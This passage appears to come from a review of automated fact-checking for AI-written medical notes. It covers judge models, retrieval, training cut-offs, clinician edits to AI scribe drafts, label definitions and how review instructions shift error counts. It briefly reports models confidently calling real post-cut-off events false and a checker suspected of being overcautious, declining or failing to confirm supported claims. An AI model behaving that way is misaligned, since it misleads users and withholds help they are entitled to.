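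VeriFact's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. With all three search methods, the drop on the doctors' sentences shrank or disappeared when the judge received the statements in order of relevance instead of date. Sorting by relevance puts the best matches at the start of the prompt, while sorting by date can leave them anywhere.

Repetition also wastes space. Clinicians often paste text from one note into the next. In one of the preprint's examples, the system searched for ten statements, but only seven remained after it removed exact duplicates, and several of those were still nearly the same. Retrieving more statements, merging near-duplicates and putting the strongest evidence first could all help, but only with claims for which the store has evidence.

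### Events after the training data ends

A judge model has no training data from after its cut-off date. If it treats its knowledge as complete, it will label true reports of later events false.

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Wired asked several chatbots about it and described their answers in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Claude first said it had no record of such an event, then searched the web and gave a correct summary with links to news reports. Perplexity told Wired that claims of a capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios, according to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

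Wired blamed such errors on the cut-off, which was September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT. CJR's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* disputes this. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question and got outdated answers only sometimes. If the cut-off were the whole explanation, the answers would have been consistently outdated. More likely, the chatbot searched the web only some of the time.

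#### Why dates are a poor test

It is hard to measure how often the cut-off causes errors, and the results conflict. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that models with older training data performed much worse on claims from after the cut-off. *CANDY* (2025) found that models did poorly on time-sensitive events when checking Chinese misinformation. But in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o scored 80 percent on claims made after its cut-off and 73 percent on earlier ones.

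One explanation is that a new claim can be about an old event. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined four claims from fact-checks published in late 2025 and found that models could check them using facts public before the models' cut-offs. General knowledge can help even when the event is new. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a model judged 800 invented claims about eight events after its cut-off and gave its basis for each verdict. It reported no reliable basis for 55 to 63 percent of the claims about four of the events, including the Paris Olympics. It reported none for 17 percent of the claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum, because conspiracy theories about the forum were already common in older text.

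The mix of true and false claims in a test may also affect a model's score. Professional fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be false. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, found that fewer than 10 percent of the claims that the American site PolitiFact selected in 2021 were correct. A model that calls every unfamiliar claim false will score well on such a set. If the later claims in the GPT-4o test were mostly false, GPT-4o's higher score on them could partly reflect a tendency to call unfamiliar claims false.

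*FutureBench* (2026) measures this more directly, because its questions are about the later events themselves. Without any accompanying text, models answered only 1.3 to 10.0 percent of the questions correctly. The researchers also gave models passages containing a planted false answer, with and without an instruction to verify. The instruction made little difference to GPT-5.1, which still repeated more than 91 percent of the planted answers. Claude 3.7 repeated fewer. But in the 247 cases where the instruction stopped it from repeating the false answer, it declined to answer 243 times and gave the correct answer only four times, so telling a model to verify can make it more cautious but doesn't supply the missing fact.

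#### What web search changed

Search can supply a fact the checker lacks, but it also introduces errors. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o check 697 claims from machine-written news stories, first from memory and then with Google search results. The stories mixed true details with invented or altered events, and 165 of the claims were true and 532 false.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
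| True claims: correct verdict | 87% | 67% |
| True claims: wrong verdict | 2.4% | 15% |
| True claims: no verdict | 11% | 18% |
| False claims: correct verdict | 38% | 70% |
| False claims: wrong verdict | 5.5% | 13% |
| False claims: no verdict | 56% | 16% |

The table leaves out the few correct verdicts that came with a wrong reason. Overall, the share of claims without a verdict fell from 45 to 16 percent. GPT-4o caught many more false claims but became worse at recognising true ones. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to bad reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing.

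The model should have withheld a verdict when a search returned nothing. Google returned no results for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o still gave the correct verdict, without a faulty reason, on 58 of them. Yao and colleagues suspect that the empty list in the prompt led the model to guess that the claim was false. On this test, a program that called every claim false would have been right 76 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o with search. The same guess would be wrong when a well-informed writer makes a true claim that is not on the web yet.

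Newer systems search more readily, but a chatbot may still not use a published article. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several models repeated misinformation about claims circulating online, both before and after it published articles on them. A checker of recent events needs to search every time and to distinguish finding no evidence from finding evidence that a claim is false.

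### Facts that nobody has published

Some claims have no direct evidence for a search to find. This is common with false rumours, because people rarely publish that something did not happen before anyone has claimed it did.

Glockner and colleagues describe a rumour that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Reputable outlets would probably have reported this if it were true, but because it was false, nobody had written that vaccine production would not kill the sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by finding the reasoning behind it, which depended on the false premise that the vaccines used squalene, an oil that manufacturers can harvest from sharks.

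To see how common this was, they studied how PolitiFact and another American site, Snopes, had refuted 100 false or mostly false claims. They set aside 25 that involved tasks such as analysing images or identifying scam websites. Of the remaining 75, the fact-checkers had refuted only 20 (27 percent) with evidence that directly ruled the claim out. For 49 claims (65 percent), the refutation depended on knowing where the claim had come from. The fact-checkers showed that the source did not support the claim in 35 of these, and that the source was not credible in the other 14, for example because it was satire. For five more claims, they found no trustworthy evidence.

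In these cases, the person who made the claim knew its source and the checker did not. Human fact-checkers can often recover the source by following the claim back through earlier posts, or by asking. The automated systems of 2022 mostly searched using the claim's wording, which may have nothing in common with the document that would refute it. One false claim was that people in the Netherlands were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the protest was about gas extraction. A report on the gas protest refutes the claim only if the checker knows that both describe the same event. A current AI agent that can run many searches could do some of this tracing if the source is public.

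Automated checkers can look better than they are when tested on claims that fact-checkers have already written about, because the published articles provide direct evidence. Glockner and colleagues showed that models trained on a large set of real claims relied on evidence leaked from fact-checkers' own articles. None of the real-misinformation datasets they surveyed had evidence that was both sufficient to refute the claims and free of such leaks. A system can do well on these datasets and still fail on a new rumour that no fact-checker has written about yet.

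Ordinary claims can lack published evidence too. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from language models' answers with Google results. The results supported 176 of the claims (55 percent) and contradicted only 9 (2.8 percent). The other 135 (42 percent) were inconclusive, nearly always because the results did not settle some part of the claim. Looking further down the list would probably not have helped much, since the annotators found the first result informative 36 percent of the time and the last one 13 percent.

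Song and colleagues took a closer look at 40 claims that their checker had labelled unsupported and found no direct evidence against them. Some claims were broad judgements, such as one about a general's leadership during a field exercise in the Philippines, which a reader would have to infer from many documents. Another was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The researchers searched extensively and found nothing for or against it. A historian who had seen such a tiger listed in a temple inventory could write the same sentence, and the checker would label it unsupported, just as if the historian had made it up. To confirm the claim, the checker would need the inventory, and only the historian could say where to find it.

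## What people add when they edit a machine draft

An editor can add knowledge like the historian's to a text that a model drafted from the available evidence. Doctors do this when they correct an AI scribe's note or a machine-written hospital summary. But editors also cut and rephrase, and some of what they add may already be in the record. How much harder the text becomes to check depends on what share of the edits add information missing from the record.

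### Five kinds of edit

Deleting claims from a draft can raise or lower the share that the record doesn't cover, depending on which claims are cut. Suppose a draft makes 40 claims and the record doesn't cover 3 of them, or 7.5 percent. If a doctor cuts 12 claims that the record covers, the uncovered share rises to 3 of 28, or about 11 percent, even though the doctor has added nothing. If the 12 include all 3 uncovered claims, the share falls to zero.

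Rewording changes the language but not the facts, so the verdict should stay the same, although an unusual abbreviation could still disrupt the search. Changes in certainty are a borderline case. "Likely pneumonia" claims less than "pneumonia", so evidence for the second normally supports the first. If an editor instead removes "likely", hedged evidence supports the new claim only in part.

Correcting a wrong claim to match the record should remove a flag, but if the record itself is wrong, the correction creates one. Such a correction isn't strictly outside the evidence, because the record does address the claim, but the editor still has information the checker lacks.

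Inference is harder to classify. The notes may list a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray without anyone having written "pneumonia". Reasonable judges can disagree about whether that evidence is enough to justify adding the diagnosis.

Information that an editor adds raises the share of claims the checker cannot confirm only if it is missing from the checker's evidence. If a doctor adds a blood result that the model overlooked but the evidence contains, the checker can confirm it. If the doctor copies a drug dose from the chart, a checker that searches the chart can confirm it, but one that searches only a recording of the visit cannot.

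All of this fits in one formula. Let the draft have *n* claims, *u* of them outside the evidence. The editor removes *d* claims, including *d*ᵤ outside the evidence, and adds *m* claims, including *m*ᵤ outside it. A replacement counts as one removal and one addition. Then

share outside the evidence after editing = (*u* − *d*ᵤ + *m*ᵤ) / (*n* − *d* + *m*)

### A worked example

A model might draft this sentence for the discharge summary of the patient who fell at home: "The patient takes warfarin and came in with pain in his left hip, and an X-ray showed no fracture." According to the notes, his right hip was painful and bruised, and the X-ray showed no fracture. The notes also list warfarin, a blood thinner, as a current medication, because someone copied an old list. He stopped taking it last month, as his daughter told the doctor. The fall is not in the notes.

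The table shows the verdict that a checker bound to the notes should give before and after each edit, under VeriFact's rules.

| Edit | Claim in the draft | Claim after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | An X-ray showed no fracture: Supported | None |
| Rewording | An X-ray showed no fracture: Supported | "XR neg for fracture": Supported |
| Added caution | An X-ray showed no fracture: Supported | An X-ray showed no obvious fracture: Supported |
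| Correction that the notes confirm | The pain was in his left hip: Not Supported | The pain was in his right hip: Supported |
| Correction that the notes contradict | He takes warfarin: Supported | He stopped taking warfarin last month: Not Supported |
| Inference | None | Bruising caused the pain: Not Supported |
| New information | None | He fell at home two days before admission: Not Addressed |

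The inference gets the label Not Supported because the notes support it only partially. They record the bruises and the pain but not the link between them. A judge that allowed ordinary medical reasoning might accept the inference.

The warfarin correction is the most worrying case because the checker passed the error in the draft and then flagged the doctor's correction. Software that sends flagged sentences back for revision could lead someone to restore the error, and the patient could be put back on a blood thinner he no longer needs.

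If the doctor keeps the X-ray finding, makes both corrections, and adds the inference and the fall, the edited sentence makes five claims, all true, and the checker flags three. The draft made three claims, two of them false, and the checker flagged one. A manager who looked only at the flags would think the doctor had made the summary worse.

### What clinicians change in AI scribe drafts

Much of the published evidence on real edits comes from a group at the University of California, Irvine, which compared AI scribe drafts from outpatient visits with the notes clinicians finalised. The group's samples probably overlap, so its studies don't independently confirm each other.

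Clinicians cut a lot when they edit AI draft notes. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections from 34,726 visits, using a dictionary that maps lay expressions to clinical ones. Lay terms fell by 28.1 percent and clinical terms by 29.1 percent, whereas clinical terms would have become more common if clinicians had mainly translated patients' language into medical language. Direct swaps, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure", accounted for only about 1 percent of the lay terms that clinicians removed.

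Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, counted sentence-level changes in 62,811 pairs of sections. Clinicians dropped 216,199 sentences (about half of all changes), inserted 165,939 (38 percent) and reworded 52,542. On average, they dropped 3.4 sentences, inserted 2.6 and reworded 0.8 per section.

The insertion count overstates how much new information clinicians added. The software matched a draft sentence with a final one only if they scored at least 75 for similarity, so a heavily rewritten sentence counts as one deletion and one insertion. The researchers may also have undercounted deletions, because they excluded sections with no final text, which probably include drafts that clinicians discarded entirely. Zhou and colleagues cite their group's earlier analysis, *From Conversation to Chart* (2026), as finding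 that finished notes are often shorter than the drafts.

#### Making statements less certain

The hedging study was mainly about words such as "likely" and "may". In reworded text, 4,803 sections gained hedging where they had none, and 3,135 lost all of it. Clinicians made statements less certain in 3,440 sections and more certain in 2,516. The most common swap was "likely" to "possibly". These counts are rough because the word list includes "or" and "if", which often don't express doubt.

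When a clinician adds a hedge to a draft note, the edit can move the note closer to the evidence or further from it, depending on why they hedged. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians who used an AI scribe. One reported saying that a diagnosis was possible, but the draft stated it as definite. Restoring "possibly" makes the note match the recording. Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection. That edit may leave the note less certain than the clinician was.

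#### Changing clinical details

A smaller study, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), examined the content of the edits that 73 clinicians in 33 specialties made to 200 notes. They made 1,804 separate changes: 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. Insertions outnumber deletions here, unlike in the count of whole sentences, probably because removing a paragraph and removing a single word each count as one deletion.

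Eight coders then sorted the edits into 713 units by topic. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40 percent, symptoms in 30 percent, medication in 27 percent and diagnoses in 26 percent. Only 7 percent switched between lay and medical language, and 4 percent involved certainty. Most edits therefore concerned facts that a checker would have to judge. The coders agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57.

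Some of the example edits seem to add information that only the clinician had. A hand surgeon replaced general remarks about symptoms with measurements for each finger. In another note, "Keppra one pump" twice a day became "Keppra 500 mg" twice a day, a dose that the patient's medication list might confirm. However, each topic code covers additions, removals and changes, so the percentages don't show how many facts were new. The researchers had no recordings and did not check whether the edits were correct.

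In interviews, 25 of the 30 clinicians described editing for precision and completeness in their specialty, and 25 described editing for billing, legal or evidentiary reasons. Several added "pertinent negatives", which are symptoms the patient had denied but the draft left out. A recording of the visit should confirm many of these, but the earlier chart may not mention them.

Billing can require details that nobody says aloud during a visit. An oncology clinician explained that consent has to be documented in detail for billing, which Guo and colleagues say means much more than comes up naturally when counselling a patient. A neurosurgeon had to make sure the history showed enough weeks of physical therapy for an insurer to approve an operation. A psychiatric clinician found the drafts' assessments badly lacking because the work involves inferring what patients mean from what they say. A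 checker would have trouble verifying edits based on such inferences, even with a perfect transcript.

### How often editors add facts the model could not have known

None of the Irvine studies compared the edits with the model's inputs. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) did so for 30,000 visits in more than 50 specialties. Several of the researchers worked at Abridge, which makes AI scribes. The team looked at the assessment and plan, the part of a note that gives the diagnosis and next steps, and called a clinical edit "ungrounded" if the inputs did not support it.

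A language model flagged 57 percent of the notes as containing at least one ungrounded edit. One of the researchers reviewed 20 notes by hand and confirmed 80 percent of the cases, so the estimated share of notes with ungrounded edits is 0.57 × 0.80, or about 46 percent. Because the review covered only 20 notes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half. It could also be higher if the model missed ungrounded edits in the other 43 percent of notes.

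So perhaps half of edited notes contain something that the model could not have taken from its inputs. This estimate counts notes, not claims or edits, so a note with one added blood result counts the same as a note that the doctor rewrote completely. One would also expect the most additions in the assessment and plan. Cho and colleagues found that clinicians added 9.2 clinical terms per section there, compared with 5.0 in the history of the present illness. A checker that searches the full chart might confirm some additions that the scribe's inputs did not support.

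The studies suggest that cutting is the most common edit and that adding facts is common too. They don't report the share of claims in the final note that the checker's evidence doesn't cover, which is the number that matters most for checking. That share probably varies a great deal between clinicians. Of the 207 clinicians Cho and colleagues grouped by editing style, 28 made very heavy changes and 4 accepted every draft section unchanged.

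### Editors who know only the record

People can edit a draft without adding outside knowledge. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) used 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health, each with one summary by a physician and one by a model. Ten resident physicians, who were not told which was which, read a patient's record for 10 minutes and then had 3 minutes to improve each summary.

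The residents edited 31.5 percent of the text in the model's summaries and 44.8 percent in the physicians', after adjusting for length. On the researchers' measure, these edits changed the meaning of the model's summaries by 2.4 percent and the physicians' by 4.9 percent. Senior hospital physicians then compared the edited versions. They rated the model's summaries as more complete but found more confabulations (invented statements) in them, and they gave both sets similar overall scores.

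These residents worked from randomly assigned records, so they presumably knew little about the patients beyond what they had just read. An automated checker with the same records would lack little of the information behind their edits, and it could help catch the inventions that their rushed editing left in. The treating doctor has more to add than these residents did and a better chance of noticing that something in the draft never happened.

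This suggests that who edits a draft may matter as much as how heavily they edit it. A colleague who tidies the draft using the chart could rewrite a third of it without adding any claims outside the evidence, while the doctor who treated the patient could add several such claims in one sentence.

### Checking a text before and after editing

VeriFact bases its projection for edited drafts on summaries that doctors wrote from scratch. Measuring the effect directly would mean running one checker over the same notes before and after doctors edited them, with people labelling the claims in both versions.

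Jeong and colleagues came close to a before-and-after test, but they simulated the edits. They had three small language models draft hospital summaries from the database that VeriFact used. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary that the patient's doctor had written. The edited drafts, like the doctors' own summaries, scored low on automated measures of how well the notes supported the text. Undoing the edits that the notes didn't support raised the scores noticeably.

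This shows that adding doctors' knowledge to a machine draft makes the text harder to confirm. It is weaker evidence of how real editing affects confirmation, because GPT-5.5 was told to add every clinical detail that appeared only in the doctor's summary. The drafts grew to between 1.5 and 2.9 times their original length on average, while the clinicians in Irvine mostly shortened theirs. Some edits also look ungrounded only because the database lacks the supporting note. The scores measure how much of the text an automated judge could confirm, not how often its verdicts were right.

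Real editing could leave a draft closer to the evidence than a summary written from scratch. By the earlier estimate, the record did not fully support 33 to 40 percent of the claims in the doctors' VeriFact summaries. If a doctor cut the 40-claim draft to 28 claims, all supported, they would have to add 14 claims that the record doesn't fully support to reach even 33 percent. That seems like a lot for someone using a draft to save time. If most doctors add two or three facts and cut the padding, agreement could fall much less than it does for text written from scratch.

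The average could still hide a problem, because the few added claims may matter most for the patient's care, and the checker is least able to confirm them.

### When a signed note becomes evidence

Once the doctor signs the summary, it joins the patient's record. Suppose the man who fell comes back six months later, and a model drafts a new summary that mentions a previous fall at home. The checker searches the record, finds the signed summary and labels the claim Supported. The first check labeled the same claim Not Addressed. Nobody has learned anything more about the fall since then, and the label changed only because the record now contains the doctor's sentence.

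If the sentence is true, the record is working as it should. The doctor knew something the notes lacked and wrote it down, which removed the asymmetry for everyone who came later. But if the daughter had confused her father's fall with an earlier one, the wrong date would have entered the record the same way, and the next checker would still support it.

A model may also invent a detail that a hurried doctor fails to notice, as happened with some of the edited summaries in New York. Once the doctor signs, the invented detail looks like any other statement by a physician, unless the system logged who wrote what. A later model can then repeat it, and a later checker will confirm it.

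Copying makes this worse. In their study of 200 notes, Guo and colleagues warn that errors in drafts are hard for later readers to detect and can spread when clinicians copy text forward. A judge model may treat five notes that repeat one unverified sentence as five pieces of evidence, especially if the copies are worded slightly differently and survive deduplication.

A correction is harder to verify than a new fact, because the old error stays in the record. After the doctor signs the summary about warfarin, the record contains one note that the patient takes it and another that he has stopped. The next checker's verdict depends on which note its search retrieves and whether the judge gives more weight to the later one. Hedges can help. If the signed note reads "possible fall", a later claim that the patient definitely fell is only partly supported, and a careful judge should flag it.

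To avoid the simplest form of this circularity, a checker has to exclude the note under review from its evidence store, as VeriFact did. Excluding every earlier note that contains an unverified claim would be much harder and would also discard a great deal of what doctors know.

Edited notes can also affect the model itself if developers train it on them. When Jeong and colleagues trained one small model on the simulated edits, the share of its claims that the patients' notes supported fell from 90 to 75 percent. The model had learned to write the kinds of details that doctors add, but without the information doctors draw on. When the researchers reversed the unsupported edits before training, the share was 88 percent. Their filter removed true additions along with mistaken ones, but that was reasonable for training because the model wasn't given the information to support either kind.

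## How checkers label claims that the evidence does not mention

When a doctor adds a fact that the notes lack, a checker that follows VeriFact's rules should label it Not Addressed. In practice, checkers often label such claims as contradicted by the evidence. Whoever handles the flag may need to correct a contradicted claim, but may only need the doctor to confirm one that the notes don't mention. Chung and colleagues kept the two labels apart for this reason. They consider a Not Addressed claim to be either a hallucination or new information that a clinician wants to add to the record.

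### Missing evidence and contrary evidence

Evidence can establish a claim, rule it out, or do neither. The typical mistake is to assume that evidence rules out a claim just because it does not establish it.

VeriFact seems to have done this in the summary about the man with an infected bile duct. The summary said he had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. According to VeriFact's explanation, the retrieved statements described extensive heart problems but did not mention cardiomyopathy, yet it labeled the claim Not Supported. The statements did not mention vomiting either, but it labeled that claim Not Addressed. One could defend the cardiomyopathy label as partial support, since the man did have heart trouble, so the two labels can be hard to tell apart.

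The tendency to choose Not Supported was strong. In one of VeriFact's best configurations, the judge labeled no sentences from the model-written summaries Not Addressed, though some clinicians had used that label there. This may be partly because the search nearly always finds something on a related subject, which the judge may mistake for contradictory evidence.

A judge model's general knowledge can cause the same mistake. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Kumar (2026) reports that GPT-4o, when given no evidence, labelled the claim that statins increase blood cholesterol as refuted, presumably because statins are drugs for lowering cholesterol. The claim is false, but the label was wrong because there was no evidence to refute it.

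Missing evidence can still count against a claim. How much depends on how likely the notes would be to mention the fact if it were true:

odds after finding no mention = odds before × P(no mention | true) / P(no mention | false)

Suppose the notes would record a real fall half the time and would never record one that didn't happen. Finding no mention of a fall then halves the odds that the patient fell. Nearly every physical examination would record a missing leg, so notes that never mention one come close to contradicting a claim that the patient has lost a leg. A clinician who treats a surprising gap as evidence against a claim may therefore be reasoning well, even if VeriFact's instructions call for the label Not Addressed. But this reasoning requires knowing how complete the notes are. In a database without ward or outpatient notes, a gap is much weaker evidence than it would be in a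 full record.

### Clinicians disagreed about the same labels

The VeriFact clinicians mostly agreed on which claims the notes supported, but agreed much less about the rest. Among claims that at least one of the three clinicians labelled Not Supported, agreement was between 31 and 34 percent, depending on the kind of text. Among claims that at least one labelled Not Addressed, agreement was 31 percent for model-written text and 46 to 51 percent for the doctors' text.

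These figures are low partly by construction, because they exclude all the easy claims that three clinicians called Supported. But they can show how often the clinicians were unanimous. All three clinicians gave different labels to 478 claims, so each of those claims received every label once. They are therefore all among the 3,402 claims that someone labelled Not Supported, and make up a share *d* of about 14 percent. Let *u* be the share of the 3,402 that all three labelled Not Supported. The remaining claims split two to one, which means that one pair in three agreed, so

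agreement = *u* + (1 − *u* − *d*) / 3

For agreement between 31.4 and 34.0 percent, *u* is between 4 and 8 percent. When one clinician labeled a claim Not Supported, the other two hardly ever both did the same. The earlier estimate of unanimity for Not Addressed was higher, at 19 percent or more for the doctors' atomic claims. The clinicians seem to have agreed much more about what it means for the notes not to mention something than about what Not Supported means.

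The definition is a plausible cause, because Not Supported covers both contradiction and partial support. Suppose the notes record a fall but not where or when, and the summary says that the patient fell at home two days before admission. Under VeriFact's rules this claim is Not Supported, because the notes support only part of it. Liu and colleagues describe Not Supported as contradiction only, which would make the claim Not Addressed, but the data keep the original labels. Anyone who trains a judge on these labels and reads Not Supported as contradiction will teach it that a vague note about a fall contradicts a more detailed claim.

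Merging the two negative labels avoids the problem and, in the VeriFact results, raised agreement on the doctors' text, but it removes a distinction that readers need to decide what to do next. An alternative is to keep contradiction as a separate label and combine partial support with missing evidence. This would suit a doctor reviewing a draft, who most needs to see direct conflicts with the record. The usual merger suits software that only has to decide whether the notes fully support a draft.

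### The same confusion in test data

Developers train and test checkers on labelled examples, and some widely used examples train them to handle missing evidence wrongly. Kumar found a clear case in SciFact, a 2020 dataset of scientific claims. Researchers usually give a model each claim with the sentences that annotators picked as evidence. Claims labelled "not enough information" have no such sentences, so the evidence field was empty in all 243 training examples with that label and filled in all the others. A model can get the label right by checking whether the field is empty, without reading the claim.

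Kumar trained four small models on SciFact, and all four scored 100 on this label, measured by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Their scores fell to between 0.3 and 27.5 when Kumar tested them on HealthVer, a set of health claims in which the evidence for the same label is relevant but inconclusive. Training in the other direction worked much better. One of the models, Mistral-7B, scored 74.3 on SciFact's missing-evidence claims after training on the same number of HealthVer examples. What a doctor adds to a note is usually closer to the HealthVer case, because the record nearly always contains something about the same illness or the same week.

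GPT-5, which was not trained on these datasets, did not lean towards contradiction. It identified 95.5 percent of the missing-evidence claims in SciFact but only 8.8 percent of the supported claims in HealthVer. Kumar suspects that its training made it overcautious. A checker like this would rarely label a well-informed doctor's claims as contradicting the record, but it would also fail to confirm many claims that the record supports.

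Tests of hallucination detectors have a related problem. To build such a test, researchers often have a model answer trivia questions and count an answer as hallucinated if it doesn't match a short reference answer. If the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and the reference answer is "Mary Shelley", a model that answers "Mary Shelley, who began it in 1816" has added a true detail that the reference lacks.

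*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways to label such an answer. Let *R* be the reference and *c* any claim in the answer.

- **Faithfulness:** the answer is a hallucination if *R* fails to establish at least one *c*.
- **Factual correctness:** the answer is a hallucination if *R* contradicts at least one *c*, or if at least one *c* is a specific factual claim that is false.

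The date in the *Frankenstein* answer makes it a hallucination by the faithfulness standard but not by the correctness standard. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers that three small models gave to 300 questions. One person labelled all the answers for factual correctness, looking things up where the reference wasn't enough, and marked 401 as containing a hallucination. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed well with the first (Cohen's kappa 0.81).

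Seven judge models then labelled the same answers twice, with one instruction based on faithfulness and another based on correctness. The table adds up the results for four of the models.

| Judge | Correct answers flagged, faithfulness instruction | Correct answers flagged, correctness instruction | Hallucinations missed, faithfulness instruction | Hallucinations missed, correctness instruction |
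|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 5% | 27% | 65% |

With the faithfulness instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged three quarters of the correct answers. The correctness instruction removed most of those false alarms but led the model to miss more hallucinations. The standard that an instruction set mattered more than its wording. When Valjakka and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's faithfulness instruction in the more structured form of the correctness instruction, the model's agreement with the human labels did not detectably improve. A terse version of the correctness instruction did no worse than the long one.

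The correctness instruction did not help every judge. With it, Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, missed two thirds of the hallucinations, up from a quarter. The model had passed a short test of applying the rule to simple cases, so it seems to have understood the rule but applied it badly to real answers.

Valjakka and colleagues point out that faithfulness is still often the right standard for summaries, where the question is what the source supports. Their correctness instruction may not carry over to medical notes, because it requires a judge to decide whether an added detail is true. What the judge learned in training often helps with trivia but not with one patient's history.

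### A rule that missing evidence never refutes

*LLMpedia*, an audit of encyclopedia articles written by language models, instructs its judge to choose "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement that is incompatible with the claim. For example, the claim that a school opened in 1920 is refuted if the evidence gives 1850, but the verdict must be "insufficient" if the evidence gives only the school's location.

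The researchers added a software check that searches the judge's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changes the verdict from refuted to insufficient when it finds one. It changed 2.3 percent of the refuted verdicts, so few explanations showed the judge breaking the rule. Refuted was still the least reliable label. A human expert reviewed 33 verdicts of each kind, all based on Wikipedia, and agreed with 82 percent of the refuted ones, 88 percent of the supported ones and 94 percent of the insufficient ones.

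Mislabelling even a small share of insufficient claims as refuted would have greatly changed the main result. For articles by GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge labelled 68.4 percent of claims supported, 30.5 percent insufficient and 1.2 percent refuted. If it had mislabelled one in ten of the insufficient claims this way, the apparent rate of false claims would have been about 4.2 percent, more than three times as high.

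*LLMpedia* attributes the model's shortfall to unverifiable claims rather than false ones, but the labels can't establish that. As the articles moved to subjects further from the starting point, the insufficient share rose from 4 to 43 percent, while the refuted share never went above 2 percent. Wikipedia covers such subjects less, but a model probably also knows less about them and may invent more. An invented birthplace for an obscure engineer would get the label "insufficient", and so would a real one that Wikipedia leaves out. The rule stops a checker from calling unmentioned claims false, but it gives readers no reason to assume that most of them are true.

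### How much the review standard moves the count

Instructions also set how much doubt a reviewer should tolerate before confirming an error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this in an audit of three commercial AI scribes. The scribes wrote 565 notes from 142 consultations, some recorded with actors as patients and some scripted by the researchers. A language model searched the notes for possible errors and passed on 5,898 that it rated important enough. Two further reviews by models then decided which of these to uphold, with a third model breaking ties.

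In the main audit, the researchers told the reviewers to reject an alleged error if rejecting it was at all defensible. The researchers repeated the review on a sample of 115 notes with 1,295 alleged errors, but told the reviewers to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same.

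| Reviewer | Instruction | Alleged errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a tiebreaker | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Uphold if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

When only the instruction changed, the share of alleged errors that Claude Opus 5 upheld rose from 9.3 percent to 79.0 percent. All 902 changed verdicts went from rejected to upheld. A few sentences in a prompt could therefore determine whether a hospital judges the same notes to be mostly clean or almost all faulty.

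Fox and colleagues call the second instruction lenient because it makes alleged errors easier to uphold, though this means the note is judged more strictly. They say neither figure is the true rate. Some evidence suggests that clinicians are closer to the higher one. Two clinicians saw a few alleged errors that the reviewers had rated important but rejected, mixed with upheld ones, without being told which was which. One clinician judged all nine of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine, and the other judged all four to be genuine. However, they accepted 29 of 30 and 16 of 16 items overall, so they may tend to agree with whatever someone flags.

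Part of the difference between the two instructions has nothing to do with missing evidence, because the alleged errors included omissions and text under the wrong heading. For these, the reviewer has to decide whether a fault is worth fixing, not whether the transcript supports a claim. Reviewers upheld only 4.3 percent of the complaints about headings when told to reject where they could, against 88.5 percent under the other instruction. In the full audit, they upheld 32 percent of the alleged errors in doses and other values and 25 percent of the alleged fabrications, both of which they could settle by reading the transcript, but only 6 percent of the alleged omissions. The instruction probably affects verdicts on invented sentences less than the jump from 9 to 79 percent suggests, although the effect would still be large.

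#### Different checkers under the same instruction

The choice of model matters too. Under the same instruction to reject, GPT-5.5 upheld nearly twice as many alleged errors as Claude Opus 5 and found fault with twice as many notes. Combining the two with a tiebreaker gave almost the same total as Claude Opus 5 alone, which did not settle which model was right. The gap between model families was wider in the trivia experiment, where GPT-5.4 flagged 76 percent of the correct answers under the faithfulness instruction and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 17 percent. Both are strong models, so they probably interpret an ambiguous instruction differently. Under the correctness instruction, which leaves less to interpret, they were only 4 percentage points apart.

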